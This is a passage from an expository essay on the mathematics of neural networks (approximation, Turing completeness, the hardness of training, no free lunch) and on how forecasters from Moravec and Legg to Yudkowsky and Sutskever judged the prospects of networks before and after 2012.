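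Leshno and colleagues still found it intriguing that the theorem needs the bias, since real neurons fire only above a threshold. For example, without a bias, units that compute sin(w·x) can never approximate a cosine. But Leshno and colleagues also noted that the exponential function works just as well without one, so the parallel with neurons is loose.

The theorem is also limited to a bounded range of inputs. The bumps that approximate x² stop at x = 1, so at x = 10 the network outputs 0 instead of 100.

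### How many units it takes

If each input's range is divided into ten cells, d inputs require 10^d bumps. Three inputs require 1,000. A 28-by-28-pixel grayscale image has 784 inputs and would require 10^784 bumps, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms", and Hornik and colleagues left for later work the question of how the required network size grows with the number of inputs.

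Cybenko's suspicion is correct, but the same difficulty applies to computer programs and brains. There are 2^784 black-and-white images of this size, or about 10^236, and each can be labeled yes or no. A network with B bits of weights can specify at most 2^B different labelings, so most of the possible labelings need about 10^236 bits. Any function that people can actually compute must be one of the rare exceptions with a short description, so the memory a typical function needs is a poor guide to how much a useful one needs.

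Functions built from small parts, like the tree of XOR networks that computes parity, are one kind of exception. Such a tree for 784 inputs has 783 parts with two inputs each. At ten cells per input, each part needs 100 bumps, so a deep network with the same structure needs 78,300. Errors in the early parts affect the later ones, so the cells may have to be much finer, but even 1,000 cells per input would require only 783 million bumps.

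Depth can also save units by reusing the same operation. Two ReLUs can compute

t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2)

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the output through another copy of t gives two peaks, a third copy gives four, and 20 copies give 524,288 peaks with only 40 ReLUs. A network with one hidden layer gets at most one bend from each ReLU. This zigzag has 1,048,575 bends, so the shallow network needs over a million units. The computer scientist Matus Telgarsky used functions of this kind in 2015 to prove that some deep networks have no shallow equivalent of reasonable size.

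These savings depend on the function. Recognizing an object plausibly involves parts, such as edges that form shapes, but this is a claim about images that no approximation theorem establishes.

### Nonlinear regression

Hornik and colleagues concluded that the theorem showed that networks' successes were "not just flukes". This goes too far, because many methods that never had such successes are universal approximators too. Weierstrass's theorem shows that polynomials can approximate any continuous function, and Cybenko compares his result to the long-known fact that sums of sine waves can do the same. A lookup table can too, if it stores one value for each cell of a fine enough grid.

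Hornik and colleagues proved that a network with n hidden units can fit any n training points exactly, but a table can do that too. If networks worked better than tables and polynomials, it had to be because their fits needed fewer parameters, were easier to find or behaved better between the training points. Polynomials, for instance, can need a very large number of parameters, since a general cubic in 784 inputs has about 81 million coefficients.

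Linear regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of fixed inputs. A network with one hidden layer uses a weighted sum of its hidden units' outputs instead, and training also adjusts what those units compute. White called this "connectionist nonparametric regression" in the title of one of his papers, using statisticians' term for fitting a flexible function to data. "Nonparametric" means that the form of the function is not fixed in advance and can become more complicated as data accumulate. In Hornik and colleagues' description, the number of hidden units would grow with the number of training examples, but slowly enough that the network doesn't merely memorize them, and the fitted function would then approach the true one.

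Warren Sarle of the software company SAS argued in 1994 that the most common networks were just nonlinear regression and classification models, which standard statistical software could fit. In papers and a 1996 textbook, the statistician Brian Ripley treated networks as one of several families of flexible classifiers and compared them with the others. This statistical view remains common. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (Ting, 2026), for example, presents neural networks as a natural extension of regression and statistical inference.

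The statisticians were right about the mathematics, and their view was a useful corrective to talk of electronic brains. It also encouraged good habits, such as asking how much data an estimate needs. But this didn't mean that networks could only do the jobs people then associated with regression. Predicting the next word of a text from the words before it is a regression problem in the same sense, and doing it very well may require a great deal of knowledge. White's guarantee concerns what happens as the data grow without limit. It doesn't establish how much data a particular task needs, and it assumes that someone can find the best-fitting weights.

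### Networks that run programs

A squaring program works for any number, whereas the row of bumps only worked up to 1. Recurrent networks can also run programs, because their loops let them keep working for as long as a problem requires. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proved that a finite recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine. McCulloch and Pitts had to add a tape to their net to do this, but Siegelmann and Sontag's network stores the tape's contents in the digits of its units' outputs.

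They treat the tape as two stacks of bits, one on each side of the machine's reading position. A stack is a pile in which only the top item is accessible. The network stores each stack as a base-4 fraction, with the digit 1 standing for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. A stack with 1 on top of 0 is 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. To put a 0 on top, the network divides by 4 and adds 1/4, which gives 0.453125. To read the top bit, it multiplies by 4, subtracts 2 and replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. This gives 0 for 0.453125 and 1 for 0.8125. To remove the 0, it multiplies by 4 and subtracts 1, which restores 0.8125. Ordinary units can perform all of these operations, because each is a weighted sum followed by a simple activation function.

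A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. In *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991), Siegelmann and Sontag simulated one with a neural network of just under 100,000 units. The 1992 version needs 1,058 units, and a later one needs 886.

The weak point is the precision required. Every bit on the stack uses two binary digits of a single unit's output, so a million bits would require a number accurate to two million binary digits. The standard 64-bit computer number format has 53 significant binary digits, enough for 26 bits of stack, and a little noise would destroy the least significant digits. If the units can output only 0 or 1, a finite network has a fixed number of possible states and can't simulate every Turing machine. Any physical computer also has finite memory, but its owner can add storage without making the existing components more precise.

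A computation of limited length doesn't need unlimited precision. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that a network of N units run for T steps is equivalent to a network without loops that has N·T units and essentially the same weights in every layer. Their 1,058-unit network takes about four steps for each step of the Turing machine it simulates, so a program that runs for a million steps on that machine becomes a network of about 4.2 billion units. If a program could do everything a person can do in a day, a finite network could do it too. But Siegelmann and Sontag worked out the weights by hand, and the proof gives no reason to think that training would find them.

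### The difficulty of training

Training can be intractable even for a tiny network. Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied a network with n yes-or-no inputs, two hidden threshold units and one threshold output unit. They proved that deciding whether any weights would make this network classify a given list of examples correctly is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but no known method finds them quickly in every case, and a quick method for one such problem would give quick methods for all of them.

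The proof translates a known NP-complete problem into a set of training examples. The problem is to divide items into two groups so that no forbidden combination falls entirely in one group. For example, if there are three items and the forbidden combinations are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, one solution puts items 1 and 3 in one group and item 2 in the other.

In the training problem, each item becomes a "no" example with a single 1 among its inputs (100, 010 and 001). Each forbidden combination becomes a "yes" example with a 1 for each of its items (here 110 and 011), and 000 is also a "yes". Each hidden unit defines a flat boundary through the space of inputs, and the boundaries must cut off every "no" from 000 without cutting off any "yes". If one boundary cuts off both 100 and 010, it also cuts off 110, because the two changes in the weighted sum add up. But 110 is a "yes", so items 1 and 2 must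 go to different hidden units. Dividing the items between the hidden units is therefore the same task as solving the puzzle. Blum and Rivest add six more examples to rule out other ways of using the output unit.

Stephen Judd had proved in 1987 that training is NP-complete for a more irregular class of networks, even if the network has to get only two-thirds of the examples right. DasGupta (1994) extended the hardness result from threshold units to a continuous activation function made of straight pieces. Mikkel Abrahamsen and colleagues later showed, in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, that finding weights with an error below a given level is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That problem is probably harder than any NP-complete problem.

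All of these results concern the worst case. They show that any fast method fails on some sets of examples, but not that it fails on photographs or sentences. They also fix the network in advance, which matters a great deal. Blum and Rivest show that if the output unit computes the XOR of the two hidden units, training is NP-complete when inputs can take three values. But they also show that a perceptron that receives the product of every pair of inputs, along with the inputs themselves, can classify any examples that this network can, and that linear programming can train it in a reasonable time. The XOR of two threshold units depends on whether their weighted sums have the same sign, which can be read from the sign of the product of those sums. For 784 inputs, the perceptron needs about 307,000 pairwise products. The larger model is easier to train here, just as adding hidden units made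 it easier for gradient descent to learn XOR.

DasGupta notes that the training problem is trivial for some sigmoid-like activation functions. Siegelmann and Sontag cite a specially chosen function of this kind with which two units can fit any set of examples. Easy training is no use when a model can fit anything, because fitting the examples then provides no evidence about new ones.

### No free lunch

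Wolpert (1996) proved in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that, averaged over all possible functions, all learning algorithms are equally good at predicting cases outside their training data. This is one of the "no free lunch" theorems.

A function with three yes-or-no inputs has eight possible cases. Suppose a learner has seen six of them, and in each the answer was the same as the first input. The cases 101 and 011 are still unseen. One learner continues the pattern and predicts 1 and 0. Another predicts the reverse, 0 and 1. Of the 256 possible functions, four agree with all six observations:

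| True answers for 101 and 011 | Correct if the learner continues the pattern | Correct if it predicts the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If the four functions are equally likely, the six observations don't help predict the other two cases. The argument doesn't depend on the pattern or on how the learner works, so it applies to neural networks, every rival method and people.

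In cross-validation, researchers hold back some of their data and choose the algorithm that predicts it best. Wolpert showed that choosing the algorithm that predicts it worst does equally well when performance is averaged over all functions.

Few people would change their methods because of the No Free Lunch theorems, and Wolpert doesn't ask them to. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) explains that weighting all functions equally is a mathematical tool, not a belief about the world. But even if some functions are more common than others, an algorithm benefits only if the common ones are those it handles well. If patterns usually broke after six cases, a learner that predicted the reverse of the pattern would do better than one that predicted its continuation.

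In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) reply that many standard algorithms are meant to learn from both data and a model, a set of candidate functions that the user supplies to suit the application. Learning theory can then show that an algorithm makes good use of the model, but not that the model is right.

Micah Goldblum and colleagues made a more empirical reply in 2023, arguing that real data are highly structured. A list of labels has structure if a description shorter than the list can reproduce it. Such lists are rare because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible lists. Of all possible lists of a given length, fewer than one in 1,000 can be shortened by more than ten bits. An average over all functions is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, which no one can predict. Goldblum and colleagues point out that real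 datasets can be compressed by far more than ten bits. They also argue that neural networks are biased toward simple functions, which makes them well suited to such data. Later research has tested this bias directly. Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025) makes a related case for very flexible models that are still biased toward simple solutions.

Wolpert objects to replies of this kind because they just assume a particular distribution of problems. They do, but the assumption has a lot of evidence behind it, and science has always relied on something similar. The theorem still rules out a purely mathematical proof that a network will generalize, because generalization also depends on what the world is like.

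### What a forecaster could infer

By 1996, a forecaster had good reason to reject the claim that some task is inherently beyond all neural networks. If any program can do the task in a limited time, some network can do it too. But this should have changed people's views only slightly. McCulloch and Pitts had shown in 1943 that nets of simple neurons can carry out logical operations, and people who doubted that a program could ever be intelligent had no reason to expect more from an equivalent network.

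Hornik and colleagues gave a more useful list of reasons a network might fail at a task: it has too few hidden units, it hasn't learned well enough, or the inputs don't determine the answer. A forecaster could expect cheaper computers to allow more hidden units, and could set aside tasks whose inputs lack the necessary information, since no other method would do better on them. The remaining question was whether networks could learn well enough. Blum and Rivest's theorem was not a reason to expect failure, because people may never need to solve the cases that make training hard. Some recent arguments that training cannot produce general intelligence depend on a similar worst-case proof.

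The theorems were even less help in predicting when networks would succeed. For the same 784 inputs, the estimates above range from 78,300 to 10^784 bumps, depending on what one assumes about the function. To predict a date, a forecaster would have had to measure how quickly errors on real tasks fell as networks and datasets grew.

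## 1988 to 2011: Forecasts made while networks looked weak

The performance of neural networks in these years gave AI forecasters little encouraging evidence. The networks became less popular in the mid-1990s as researchers turned to other methods, particularly the support vector machine (SVM), which Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues developed at Bell Labs. An SVM is a close relative of the perceptron. The perceptron rule stops at any boundary that separates the two classes, whereas an SVM finds the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side. Finding that boundary is an optimization problem with no bad local minima, so training can't get stuck in one.

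SVMs can also draw curved boundaries. They need only a number for how similar two examples are. If that number is (x·y + 1)², where x·y multiplies the matching inputs of examples x and y and adds up the results, the SVM behaves like a linear classifier that receives the product of every pair of inputs, without having to list those products. This gave users much of the flexibility of a hidden layer without the difficulty of training one.

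Reading handwritten digits was one of the things neural networks did best. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues reported that their network LeNet-5 misread 0.95% of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of digits. Banks used related networks to read checks. But the best SVM in the same comparison misread only 0.8%. In 2000 the organizers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference noticed that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, as Patrice Simard and colleagues at Microsoft recalled in 2003.

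### Moravec's estimate of the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecast on the brain's computing power instead. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he started with the retina, because he knew how much computing a robot needs to do similar work. The retina reports on about a million patches of an image, roughly ten times a second. An efficient program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in one patch, so matching the retina takes

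1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions per second. AI programs in 1998 ran at about 5 × 10^8 instructions per second, so computers had to become 200,000 times faster, or between 17 and 18 doublings in speed. Moravec expected this to take 20 to 30 years, with cheap machines becoming powerful enough in the 2020s. He expected robots with human-level intelligence by about 2040.

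Moravec's argument is biological in that he used the brain to estimate how much computing power intelligence requires. He wasn't arguing that AI should imitate neurons, and he used ordinary computer programs to work out the conversion rate from brain to computer.

The hardware forecast was accurate. A graphics card that Nvidia released in January 2025 for $1,999 performs about 10^14 arithmetic operations per second. But IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer had reached ten times that speed in 2008, and nobody knew how to make it intelligent. The estimate leaves out training, among other things. The largest language models of 2023 took on the order of 10^25 operations to train, which would take that graphics card about 3,000 years. Gwern Branwen, a writer who has followed neural networks since the 2000s, considers Moravec's record "pretty good" but thinks he downplayed training, overestimated progress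 in robotics and tended to expect things too early.

### Shane Legg's date

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, wrote in a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He now gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the expected value, and added that when AGI arrived, skeptics would deny it. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, reports that Legg's 90% interval ran from 2018 to 2036.

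Legg based his reasoning partly on the growth of computing. By Al Fin's account, he expected computers capable of 10^18 operations per second to be commonplace by 2020. This was too optimistic, since no supercomputer reached that speed on the standard benchmark until 2022.

The other part was neuroscience and new learning methods. Legg guessed that within ten years, deep belief networks and several related techniques would produce models able to "fill the role of cortex within an AGI". A deep belief network is a stack of layers trained one at a time on unlabeled data, each learning to model the patterns in the layer below. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced the method in 2006, with an error rate of 1.25% on the MNIST handwritten digits, against 1.4% for an SVM. The improvement was small, so it could look like a breakthrough only to someone who thought the brain learns in a similar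 way.

Researchers largely abandoned layer-by-layer training within a few years, and the transformer's design draws little on the cortex. Branwen wrote in 2023 that "everyone except Shane Legg was wrong" about the prospects and timing of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. But he also pointed out that Legg's case rested partly on discoveries about the brain that turned out not to matter much. Legg was right that learned networks would become powerful in the 2020s and that computing would be important, but mostly wrong about which techniques would make them powerful.

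In December 2011 Legg kept his dates and added a forecast that was easier to check. He expected that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI" that had learned basic vision, sound processing, movement and language, and could solve simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019, separate networks had learned most of these skills, but no well-known system combined them. DeepMind's Gato came closer in 2022. It was a single transformer that could caption images, hold conversations, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it did not process sound.

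The main forecast is still unresolved. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg now distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. He defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would also cover exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories. He thought minimal AGI could arrive in roughly two years, gave it a 50% chance by 2028, and expected full AGI three to six years after it.

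Legg's new estimate is more optimistic than his old one, even though the date has barely moved. In 2011 he described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates. With his mode and mean, such a distribution gives about a 55% chance that human-level AGI arrives before 2028. But much of that probability was for years before 2026, so if AGI had not arrived by then, the chance for the next two years would be only about 25%. Either recent progress has made Legg more confident, or "minimal AGI" is an easier target than the one he had in mind in 2011.

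### Too unlike a brain

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot and then founded a neuroscience institute, also took the brain as his model but rejected the neural networks of the time. In *On Intelligence* (2004), he objected that they mostly ignored time, had little or no feedback from later layers to earlier ones, and looked nothing like the layered, hierarchical cortex. He was optimistic about intelligent machines but thought engineers first had to work out how the cortex works.

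Hawkins was right about how neural networks differed from the brain, and some of the features they lacked proved useful. A language model handles sequences, and its chain of thought provides a kind of feedback. But engineers added these features without a theory of the cortex, and they kept backpropagation. Hawkins drew a reasonable list of things to try from his comparison with the brain, but it also led him to expect too little from networks that worked differently.

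### Yudkowsky on marketing and mathematics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on making advanced AI safe, had little patience for comparisons between neural networks and the brain. His November 2008 post *Logical or Connectionist AI?* describes a neural network as "a system with continuous parameters and differentiable behavior traveling up a performance gradient". This is equivalent to gradient descent, since raising performance means lowering the loss. He argued that neural networks had been promoted as a rebellion against logic, when their real advantage was better mathematics.

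Most of the post attacks one argument for networks, roughly that logical systems have failed to produce real AI, so intelligence must not be logical, so researchers should use neural networks. Yudkowsky replied that this works only if logic and neural networks are the only options, because the failure of one technique doesn't show which of the many others will succeed. He applied the same standard to networks, which had also been "failing" for 30 years, and said that this alone didn't justify any conclusion. But he objected to people still calling them revolutionary.

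The next day's post, *Failure by Analogy*, asks why anyone who expects intelligence from a network because it resembles a human brain shouldn't compare it to an earthworm's brain instead. Yudkowsky wrote that a typical network resembled biology "around as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim". Perhaps brains work well because of the enormous amount of natural selection behind their design, and neurons are just the material evolution had available. He also mocked the idea of calculating the brain's operations per second, buying a computer that fast and waiting for intelligence to emerge. (He returned to this criticism in 2021, in response to a much more detailed forecast called Bio Anchors.)

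A commenter using the name Marvin Minsky replied to the first post that networks without loops still couldn't tell whether a figure was connected, unless the number of layers was comparable to the number of points on the retina. He admitted he had no proof, and far fewer layers are enough. A network can start by recording which active points are neighbors. In each round, it then links two points if both are already linked to some third point, which doubles the longest path it can detect. Nine rounds cover paths of up to 512 steps, enough for a 400-point retina. With two layers per round and a few more to check the result, this takes about 20 layers. This network would also need over 500 million units, so the commenter was right that the task is awkward for networks without loops.

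Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't surprised that nobody had trained a network to do this, and added, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts."

### The dispute over what Yudkowsky meant

After language models succeeded, readers on the forum LessWrong argued about whether these posts had been a mistake. A defender wrote that Yudkowsky was not saying "you can't make an AI out of neural networks", only that a design doesn't become intelligent by sharing one feature with the brain. Branwen also argued that Yudkowsky had never denied that networks could work. According to Branwen, Yudkowsky mainly objected that nobody could understand networks well enough to make them safe, and he was wrong about the timing. A book chapter Yudkowsky published in 2008 supports this interpretation. In it, he lists neural networks among techniques that had "grown in power" over decades, and complains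 that they are opaque.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, collected passages from the posts and argued that Yudkowsky was "also mocking neural network-driven hopes themselves". Turner asked whether the passages read like the work of "someone who actually anticipated the modern revolution". Another critic pointed to *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, from December 2008, in which Yudkowsky listed ways people hope to build AI without understanding intelligence, including running the most advanced neural network algorithms on powerful computers. Yudkowsky accepted that copying a brain exactly or repeating evolution would eventually work, but did not say the same of neural networks.

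The defenders are right that the argument in *Failure by Analogy* is sound whether or not networks succeed. But Turner is right that Yudkowsky also doubted the networks themselves. The list of methods and the remark about being no fan of neurons are hard to explain otherwise. Yudkowsky later made a similar mistake about transformers. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was "past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us", and agreed that his intuition had been wrong.

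He seems to have been doubtful because he believed people must understand intelligence to build it. He compared AI to flight, arguing that engineers need a concept of lift and can't just observe that birds somehow fly. One critic replied that the Montgolfier brothers thought smoke made their balloons rise. The cause was actually hot air, but the brothers still made balloons that flew because they could build and test them. Gradient descent makes such trial and error especially powerful, because it improves millions of weights without anyone knowing what each should do. The people who trained the first large language models understood gradient descent well but had no general theory of intelligence.

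### Readings and forecasts

Ilya Sutskever, a student of Hinton's who later co-founded OpenAI, was more hopeful around 2010. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled thinking that backpropagation would work but being unsure whether there would be enough computing power for a convincing result. He also argued from the brain that a network with ten large layers might be enough to recognize objects. A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, and people can recognize an object in about a tenth of a second, so recognition can't take more than about ten sequential steps. This is a better argument than pointing to a general resemblance to the brain, because one can infer from it what size of network to build and which tasks it should be able to do.

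| Forecaster | Reading | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Biological: the brain as a measure of computing power | Cheap hardware in the 2020s, human-level robots by about 2040 | The hardware arrived on time |
| Legg, 2009 | Biological, with computing trends | Human-level AGI, most likely in 2025 | Late, but within his 90% interval |
| Hawkins, 2004 | Biological | Little from networks so unlike the cortex | Wrong about those networks' successors |
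| Branwen, about 2008 | Biological | Networks would work, but only in the distant future | Progress came much sooner |
| Sutskever, about 2010 | Biological and mathematical | Networks would work with enough computing power | Right |
| Sarle and Ripley, 1994 to 1996 | Mathematical | No forecast of general AI; networks as statistical models | Right about the mathematics |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Mathematical | No date; little confidence in networks | Too pessimistic |

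The two boldest forecasts in the table were based on the biological reading, and so was one dismissal. Nobody was optimistic because of the mathematical reading alone. Yudkowsky's description of a network would fit in a modern textbook, but a forecaster can't work out how well a system will eventually perform just from knowing that it improves by following a performance gradient.

### Why networks seemed so far away

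Branwen's recollection is a useful test because he accepted the argument from the brain. He considered it "so obviously correct" that networks must be able to produce AGI, since humans are neural networks, yet in 2008 they still seemed to him "a colossally long way away". He recalled that even Jürgen Schmidhuber, an energetic promoter of his own lab's work, had nothing better to show than a win in a contest on simple handwriting. Branwen was writing 15 years later and the details are slightly off, since the lab's best-known handwriting wins began in 2009, but his account fits the published results. He was pessimistic about timing, and the networks' poor performance explains this better than any view about what networks were.

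The poor performance was partly due to small computers. Moravec pointed out that most AI programs had run at around a million instructions per second until about 1990, a hundred-millionth of his estimate for the brain. In 2010, Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's lab provided more direct evidence that ordinary backpropagation, a method from the 1980s, had needed more computing and more varied data. They used it to train large networks on MNIST, with a graphics processor that made training roughly 40 times faster and extra examples made by distorting the images. The error rate fell to 0.35%, lower than any earlier result, although the networks had no special wiring for images.

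This also explains why Moravec and Legg were optimistic when others weren't. Most people judged networks by what they could do at the time, while Moravec and Legg extrapolated the growth of computing and used the brain to estimate how much would be enough.

Decades of failed promises probably made things worse. The conference organizers' observation suggests that the term "neural networks" had become a liability, although the papers with it in their titles may simply have been weaker. Yudkowsky's irritation was also largely with the marketing, which he said was 30 years old. The brain comparison may have hurt networks indirectly, by attracting exaggerated claims that careful readers learned to ignore. But it can't have been the only reason for his doubts, because he had already set it aside and described the mathematics correctly, and he still saw no reason to expect much.

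Legg and Sutskever show that thinking of networks as brains didn't always lead people to underrate them. But there are too few cases to show how much this view affected forecasters on average, and the forecasters differed in many other ways, including how closely they followed hardware trends and whether they worked on networks themselves. Some may also have found comparisons with the brain more convincing because they already expected networks to succeed.

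They are also the forecasters people remember. Hugo de Garis, a researcher in Japan, set out in the 1990s to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001, and fell far short. If Legg had also chosen 2001, his enthusiasm for neuroscience would look like a reason not to trust the brain as a guide. His date was not especially unusual either. Armstrong and Sotala found in 2012 that more than a third of the dated AI predictions they had collected put AI 15 to 25 years away, and in 2009 Legg's most likely year was 16 years away. In his favor, Legg had been naming the same year for a decade, whereas many people keep predicting that AI is about 20 years away as the years pass.

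Armstrong and Sotala also separate predictions of dates from claims about whether an approach can work. Yudkowsky's posts fall in the second group, which is one reason the dispute over them has lasted so long. Legg's forecast can turn out wrong in 2036, but Yudkowsky gave no date, no probability and no task that networks would fail to do. To measure the effect of the biological reading, someone would have had to ask many researchers in 2008 how they thought of networks and what they expected networks to be able to do by 2015 and 2025.

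## 2012 to 2019: "General programs" or "just curve fitting"

Neural networks stopped looking weak in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an annual contest on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Each program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each photograph belonged to. Their network, now known as AlexNet, missed the right answer on 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the second-best entry. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the network, whose basic version had 60 million adjustable numbers and took five to six days to train on 1.2 million images using two graphics cards.

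AlexNet's early layers are convolutional, so each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, and the same weights are used at every position. The first layer has 96 sets of weights, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colors, for a total of about 35,000 weights. A single unit connected to the whole image would need 150,528. Reusing weights also helps with a weakness Rosenblatt acknowledged in the perceptron, because a layer that learns to detect a corner on the left of an image can also detect one on the right.

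In an introduction added in 2017, the three recalled that a leading conference had recently rejected a paper by Yann LeCun on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They concluded instead that, with enough data and computing power, "learning beats programming" for complicated tasks.

Some people still based their arguments on the brain. In *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander contrasted an engineer, who sees a dog-recognizing network as one tool among many, with a biologist, who notices that the brain uses similar cells for perception, thought and motivation. The biologist would expect small changes to let such networks do much more than recognize dogs. But the best-known arguments of the period did not rely on comparisons with the brain. Both optimists and skeptics described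 a network as a function fitted to data, but they disagreed about how much such a function could do.

### New names for neural networks

In a 2015 essay, the machine learning researcher Christopher Olah described three competing narratives about deep learning. The first drew on neuroscience. In the second, each layer re-describes the data in a way that makes the task easier. In the third, networks are probability models that infer hidden variables. Olah extended the second narrative and speculated that deep learning combines optimization with functional programming, a style of programming that builds complicated functions out of simpler ones.

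A fold, a standard tool of functional programming, works through a list while updating a running result. Folding addition over 2, 3 and 5 gives 2, then 5, then 10. A recurrent network that reads a sentence also performs a fold, except that training determines how each word updates the result. Edge's *Differentiable Programming* makes a similar comparison. Reusing weights in several places, as AlexNet does, is like calling one function from several places in a program.

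LeCun took up the term in a January 2018 Facebook post, *Differentiable Programming*. He admitted it was little more than a rebranding of deep learning, but thought it drew attention to an important practice. People were assembling software from blocks with adjustable parameters, sometimes with loops and conditions that depended on the input, and training the result from examples. The name "neural network" obscures this because it suggests fixed, brain-like wiring. LeCun also warned that the approach would not be enough for "true" AI, an argument he later developed into a case against language models.

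Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, objected less to the word "neural" than to people calling networks just another classifier. In *Software 2.0* (2017), he described them as a new way to write programs. A person collects examples of the desired behavior and chooses an architecture, and gradient descent searches for weights that produce the behavior. Such a search is hard with ordinary code. *Spaces of programs and synthesis* (dmurfet, 2018) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's warning that changing a single bit of a program can have drastic consequences. But a small change to a network's weights usually has a small effect, so gradient descent can find which changes improve the network.

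Karpathy expected networks to take over wherever it is easier to check a program's behavior than to write the program. He concluded that AGI would "certainly be written in Software 2.0", but did not define AGI or say when it would arrive. His examples, which included speech, translation and Go, were good evidence that the method was spreading, but weaker evidence that it would extend to everything people can do.

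In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from the history of AI. Researchers on chess, Go, speech and vision had built human knowledge into their programs, but methods that relied on more computing eventually won in each field. Sutton thought search and learning were the two methods that could keep improving as computers became cheaper. He warned against building in "how we think we think", which counts against using either the biological or the cognitive reading of networks as a guide to design.

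Sutton chose his four examples knowing how they had turned out. Neural networks also contain human knowledge. Krizhevsky and colleagues acknowledged that convolution makes strong assumptions about images, including that nearby pixels are related. A fair version of the lesson is that designers should build in only what will still help when much more computing is available. This was good advice for the years that followed, though it's hard to know in advance which assumptions will still help.

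### Learning random labels

If a network can become almost any program, it could also become a useless one that memorizes its training data. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories. When they replaced every label with a random one, a standard image network still learned all 50,000, but it did no better than chance on new images. The same network trained on the true labels classified more than 85% of new images correctly.

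Hornik and colleagues had proved that suitable weights exist for any set of examples. Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary gradient descent can find them even when the labels are random, and that random labels only modestly increase training time. The hardness theorems of the previous decades did not rule this out, because the networks had far more weights than they needed to fit the examples.

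The result undermined a standard explanation of generalization. Suppose a learner has 1,000 rules to choose from and finds one that fits 100 examples. The probability that a rule that is wrong at least 10% of the time fits them all is at most 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, so the chance that any of the bad rules does is less than 3%. This guarantee depends on having few rules to choose from, so it doesn't apply to a network that can fit every possible set of labels.

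Capacity can't explain why networks generalize, because the same network generalized when trained on true labels but not on random ones. Zhang and colleagues also turned off the usual techniques for discouraging memorization, and the networks still did well on new images. The explanation must involve patterns in the data and the inductive bias that leads training to one perfect fit instead of another. Researchers have made progress, but in April 2026 the AI company Imbue wrote that there was still no unified scientific account of why training works.

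Skeptics can fairly cite the experiment to argue that a good fit doesn't imply understanding. But with true labels, the networks performed far above chance on new images, so the experiment isn't evidence that networks only memorize.

### Functions and causal models

Adnan Darwiche, an AI researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), argued in 2017 that recent successes came from fitting functions, but that human-level intelligence also needs models. He gave the example of a balloon that raises a lever as it fills with air. Measurements are enough to fit a function that predicts the lever's height from the amount of air. But the function doesn't describe the mechanism, so it can't predict what happens if someone pinches the balloon. Adding an input for pinching would solve that problem but leave countless others.

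Darwiche agreed that all behavior, intelligent or not, can be described as a function. He asked whether the functions for cognitive tasks are small enough to evaluate without explicit reasoning, and whether people have enough data to fit them. He considered Go an open case because AlphaGo combined networks with search. Soon after, in October 2017, DeepMind partly answered the question by showing that a fitted function could play Go very well, but that search still made it much stronger. AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without search, compared with 3,144 for the program that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185.

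Judea Pearl, also at UCLA, turned the objection into mathematics. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he divided questions into three levels, often called the ladder of causation:

- Association, P(y | x): how likely is y among cases where x happens to be true?
- Intervention, P(y | do(x)): how likely is y if someone makes x true?
- Counterfactuals, P(y_x | x′, y′): if x′ and y′ actually happened, how likely is it that y would have happened under x instead?

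Information from one level is generally not enough to answer questions at a higher one. For example, suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, half of them severely, and doctors mostly give a drug to the severe cases:

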